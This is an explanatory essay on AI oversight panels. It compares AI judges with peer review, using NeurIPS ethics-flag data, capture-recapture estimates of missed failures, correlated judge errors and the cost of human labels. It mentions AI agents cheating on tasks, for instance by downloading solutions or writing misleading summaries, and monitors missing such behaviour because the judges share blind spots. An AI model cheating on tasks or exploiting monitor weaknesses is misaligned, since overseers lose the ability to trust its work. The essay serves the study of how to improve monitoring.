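A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, so a higher score doesn't mean better judgment. The changes moved teams back towards the balance that a single agent chose. Similarly, if a panel looks for cheating, making one judge responsible for checking the whole record might catch more cases, but testers would also need to count the extra false alarms.

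<!-- Note for the editor: the following come from background knowledge, not the supplied pages, and need checking: Fogelholm 2012, Pier 2017, the outcome of the Stelmakh trial, Khan 2024, Kenton 2024 and the ChatEval figures. The supplied pages name only three of Wei and colleagues' six remedies and give no separate results for them. -->

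## Where does the comparison with peer review fail for AI oversight?

Peer reviewers mostly judge how good a paper is, and conferences like NeurIPS accept about a quarter of submissions. But AI oversight often means finding a few serious failures among thousands of outputs. For that task, agreement between judges reveals little about the failures they all miss, and even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than real ones. AI judges may also have the same weaknesses as the systems they judge. Oversight is easier than peer review in one respect, because testers can check some verdicts directly.

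### Ethics flags at NeurIPS

One part of peer review does resemble a search for misconduct. At NeurIPS 2021, reviewers could tick a box to send a paper to ethics reviewers, for instance because it used personal data without consent. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*).

Of the 882 papers that went to two committees, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. The committees agreed on 96% of papers because both left nearly all of them unflagged. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.11, compared with 0.34 for the same committees' decisions to accept or reject. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag.

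The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many papers deserved a flag. The second committee flagged 3 of the first committee's 23 papers, or 13%. If it also caught 13% of all the papers that deserved a flag, the total is

22 / (3 / 23) = 23 × 22 / 3 ≈ 169

The committees flagged 42 different papers between them, so they would have missed about 127. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from how many animals turn up in both of two catches.

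An overlap of three is a small basis for an estimate. An overlap of two would have given 253, and an overlap of five 101. Chapman's formula, which adjusts the estimate for small counts, gives (24 × 23) / 4 − 1 = 137.

The estimate also assumes that every flag was right, and many weren't. When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both reported no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%. If 35% of each committee's flags were false but the three shared ones were right, the estimate drops from 169 to 71. Ecologists have the same problem with genetic samples. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that an identification error creates a "ghost" animal that is never found again, which inflates the population estimate.

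Shared misses have the opposite effect. The method assumes that the committees notice problems independently and that all problems are equally easy to notice. If some are more obvious than others, both committees will tend to find the obvious ones, and the estimate will be too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) also describes this known weakness. In the extreme case, another 100 papers could have problems that no reviewer would notice, and the estimate would still be 169.

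Reviewers did overlook whole categories of problem. Late in the process, the programme chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. They also found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices.

Later flag rates don't show how many papers reviewers miss. NeurIPS reports that reviewers flagged 4.4% of submissions in 2022 and 3.8% in 2023. Even the lower estimate, 71 of the 882 papers, is 8%. Either reviewers continued to miss many papers, or the estimate is still too high.

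### What agreement can't reveal

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) works out what we can learn from a screening system's data about the items it misses. In the paper's setup, several AI agents each nominate items for an expert, who looks only at the nominated ones.

There is a proof that agreement alone can't show whether agents are right, however many there are. For example, suppose judges see only an agent's summary of its own work, and an honest agent and a cheating one write the same summary. No rule for combining the judges' verdicts can then tell the two agents apart. The judges might unanimously clear both, and their verdicts would look the same whether cheating was rare or common.

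At a hypothetical conference, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of these. Each additional kind of evidence makes it clearer how many of the acceptable papers the AI reviewers found.

| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts on the 200 nominated papers | The AI reviewers found between 13% and 100% of the acceptable papers |
| Which AI reviewers nominated each accepted paper | They found at most 44%, unless they tend to find different papers |
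| Experts' verdicts on 192 random papers from the other 800 | The number of missed papers, to within about 50 |

The 44% figure comes from the overlap between reviewers. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first two reviewers each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another 6. They therefore missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, and 120 / (120 + 150) is 44%. The same formula gives 20 × 19 / 3 = 127 missed papers at NeurIPS. If all the flags were right, 127 would be a minimum, because reviewers tend to miss the same papers.

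Only the third row, an audit of items that nobody nominated, can estimate the number of misses without assuming how the judges err. The size of the audit depends on how precise the estimate needs to be, not on the number of judges. In the example, it would use 192 of the 200 budgeted expert reviews. But a fourth AI reviewer similar to the others would find at most 30 of the acceptable papers that were missed, and at least 150 were missed.

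NeurIPS could have used an audit to choose between the two estimates. Ethics reviewers could have read 100 random papers that neither committee flagged. They would have found problems in about 15 of them if the total was 169, and in about 5 if it was 71.

### An audit of unanimous verdicts

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, audited a real panel of four models that read passages from 15,600 companies' annual reports and looked for numerical limits in their loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two other models then read a sample of the reports in full, and Gun settled their disagreements.

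When all four models found a limit, they were right in 138 of 140 sampled reports. When all four found none, they were wrong in 16 of 220. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn and adding misses known from another test, Gun estimates that 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong. In about one in eight of the reports that contained a limit, all four models missed it. The Dawid-Skene method, which uses only the models' verdicts, put the chance that a unanimous negative was wrong below one in 10,000.

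All 16 misses came from instructions or software that the models shared:

- In eight reports, the prompt didn't ask the models to record that kind of limit.
- In five, keyword rules had left the relevant clause out of the passages.
- In two, the limit was a formula, and the software counted only numbers.
- In one, all four models found the limit, but the sentence ran across a page break and the software couldn't match their quotations to the text.

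More diverse models wouldn't have fixed any of these problems. The size of the problem depends on what counts as a limit. If only the most standard kind counts, the error rate among unanimous negatives falls to about 1%.

Conference reviewers share a form and guidelines, but each decides what to look for in a paper. Judges on an AI panel usually share much more. CAISI's three models, for example, could all miss a kind of cheating that their shared rubric leaves out.

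### When failures are rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain a failure, and a judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other records. It will raise 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags will be correct.

With three such judges, a tester could investigate a record if any judge flags it, or only if at least two do. The table compares these rules for independent errors and for shared errors. In the shared case, all three judges miss the same 4 failures and wrongly flag the same 198 harmless records, while their remaining errors are independent. Each judge is as accurate as in the independent case, and the judges' errors correlate at just under 0.4, close to the correlation Kohli measured.

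| | Failures caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Any judge flags, independent errors | 99.9 | 1,412 | 7% |
| Most judges flag, independent errors | 97 | 72 | 58% |
| Any judge flags, shared errors | 96 | 1,062 | 8% |
| Most judges flag, shared errors | 95 | 225 | 30% |

Majority voting and investigating every flag both work less well when judges share errors. Investigating every flag would miss 1 failure in 1,000 if errors were independent, but it misses 4 in 100 when they are shared. It then catches only one more failure than a majority vote and raises over 800 more false alarms.

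The majority rule does well here because each judge catches most failures. It would have worked badly for ethics review at NeurIPS, where one reviewer's flag was enough. Only 8 papers at the conference had flags from more than one reviewer, so requiring two flags would have discarded 97% of the cases.

Real judges share some kinds of error more than others. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by two different models together found 56.7% of 150 known errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. Both figures are lower than they would be if the reviews missed errors independently. False alarms may overlap less. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer logs for signs of an attack. Most false alarms came from only one or two models, so a majority vote would have removed them.

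Replacing the judge with a more sensitive one usually increases false alarms too. Across the models in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI monitors detect misbehaviour, miss rates and false-alarm rates had a correlation of −0.54.

False alarms became the main problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how its staff changed 21 AI judges that each look for one kind of failure. They ran many of the judges several times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. They also chose the best model for each judge and rewrote the rubrics to count only clear failures. On a set of test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43.

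The staff made these changes together, so it's unclear how much the repeated runs contributed to the result. Repeated runs also left some mistakes in place. One judge, which checks whether a response covers everything the user asked for, still raised 20 flags after the changes. It raised a flag only when a response failed the check in all five runs, but all 20 flags were false.

Rare failures also make audits harder. In the example with shared errors, a majority vote leaves about 9,680 records unflagged. If people read 300 of these at random and found no failures, the rest could still contain about 95 (the 95% upper limit), as many as the panel caught. To rule out ten or more missed failures, they would have to read about 2,500 records without finding a failure.

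### Some verdicts can be checked

Some of the verdicts AI judges give can be checked in ways that a peer reviewer's verdict on a paper's importance cannot. A program can often check whether a calculation is right, and a person can look at the record of an agent's actions to see whether it downloaded the solution to its task.

Such checks helped in a test by Zubeldia and colleagues, who planted errors in astrophysics papers. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 91% of the numerical errors when it could run code and use other tools, and 79% when it could not. For mathematical errors, the figures were 71% and 55%. There were only about 45 errors of each type, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

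Checking sources can help too. Skepthical, a reviewing system the team built, retrieves the papers a manuscript cites and checks what the manuscript says about them. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew the cited work.

Testers also know which records contain planted failures, so they can measure how many a panel misses without searching thousands of records for real ones. The measured miss rate applies to real failures only if they are about as hard to spot as the planted ones. MagicSchool's judges caught all 570 severe failures that staff had created as a test, but staff had made these failures unmistakable and dropped borderline ones.

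### When the judge resembles the system it judges

Conferences don't let people review papers by their recent co-authors. The equivalent rule for AI would stop models from judging their own answers, but that doesn't go far enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges also favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own.

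The study measured the similarity of two models from their answers to multiple-choice questions, using a formula like the one for kappa. Chance agreement is how often the two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, so choosing the same wrong answer counts as agreement but choosing different wrong answers does not.

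Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Among models of equal accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the judge's marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

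This result is a correlation from a study that did not experimentally vary how similar the models were, and the models are now old. But it fits Kim, Garg and colleagues' finding that a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer. This held after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each model's errors.

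A formula from Gorbett and colleagues shows how much this weakens oversight. When two models judge the same claims, the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing is

share exposed = 1 − rate of shared errors / error rate of the more accurate model

Suppose a system wrongly accepts 5% of false claims and its checker wrongly accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both, so the checker catches 90% of the system's errors. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, 3.1% get past both, and the checker catches only 38%.

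The comparison with peer review also weakens when developers train a system to raise a judge's score, because the score can then rise without the substance of the system's output improving.

### What human labels can buy

People's verdicts can reveal errors that AI judges share, but they are expensive. Testers can stretch them by combining a few human labels with many AI verdicts. To estimate how often a model answers correctly, they

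1. have the AI judge mark a large number of answers and calculate the share it accepts;
2. have people mark a small random sample of answers that the judge has also marked;
3. measure how much higher or lower the judge's average is than the people's on that sample, and correct the figure from step 1 by that amount.

This removes the judge's bias on average. With the best weighting of the two sources, the estimate is at most as precise as one from 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the people's.

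*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can do better with right-or-wrong verdicts unless it uses further information about the items. It also proves that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the judged model's answers. In that case, an estimate from 200 human labels and any number of AI verdicts is no more precise than one from 400 human labels alone.

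For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a judge makes 100 mistakes marking the answers, accepting 50 wrong ones and rejecting 50 right ones. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct marks is then 0.44, and adding those verdicts to 200 human labels gives only as much information as 250 human labels would. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so only half of the answers it rejects are wrong.

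The proof applies to any cheap source of verdicts, including a panel's majority vote. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the judge is much better than the model it judges. In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons with yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

Rare failures reduce the gain further. In the example with 100 failures among 10,000 records, the single judge's flags correlate at only 0.36 with the real failures. Using this judge would improve the estimate of the failure rate only as much as having about 15% more human labels.

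A related method, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses, uses labelled items to estimate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates. In the same example, the judge flags 5.85% of records, although only 1% contain a failure. The corrected rate is

(flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%

The correction is sensitive to small errors when failures are rare. If the tester estimated the false-alarm rate at 4% when it was actually 5%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.2%, more than double the true one. An error of one percentage point would be typical if the tester estimated the false-alarm rate from about 475 labelled harmless records.

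### Panels of people and models

People can also sit on the panel itself. In the earlier example of eight AI judges, adding one person helped far more than adding a ninth model, because the person's errors were independent of the models' errors. In practice, people's errors are only partly independent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) had people and four AI models judge whether images offered as legal evidence were real. The correlation between two models' correctness on the same images was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models.

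Two models correlated at 0.75 would be equivalent to 1.1 independent judges, and a person and a model correlated at 0.3 would be equivalent to 1.5, if their scoring errors were equally large and had correlations similar to these.

People and models also notice different flaws in research. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human expert found four errors in how cancer studies presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of these, but it also found three that the expert had missed. The numbers are tiny, but when asked about limitations, the models again tended to repeat each other while the experts raised different points.

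A person can be useful even if they are less accurate than the AI judge overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the items where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people only those items made the combined ratings more accurate than the AI's alone.

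Putting people and models in the same discussion may work less well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes groups of one person and two AI judges. One AI judge started from sound premises and the other from mistaken ones. Listening to a debate raised the accuracy of the AI judges with sound premises from 84% to 99%, but they lost this gain when the group deliberated. After deliberation, AI judges with mistaken premises were right 24% of the time, and people with mistaken premises 42%. The study measured the accuracy of each judge, not of a group vote, but its results are a reason to record everyone's verdict before the group deliberates.
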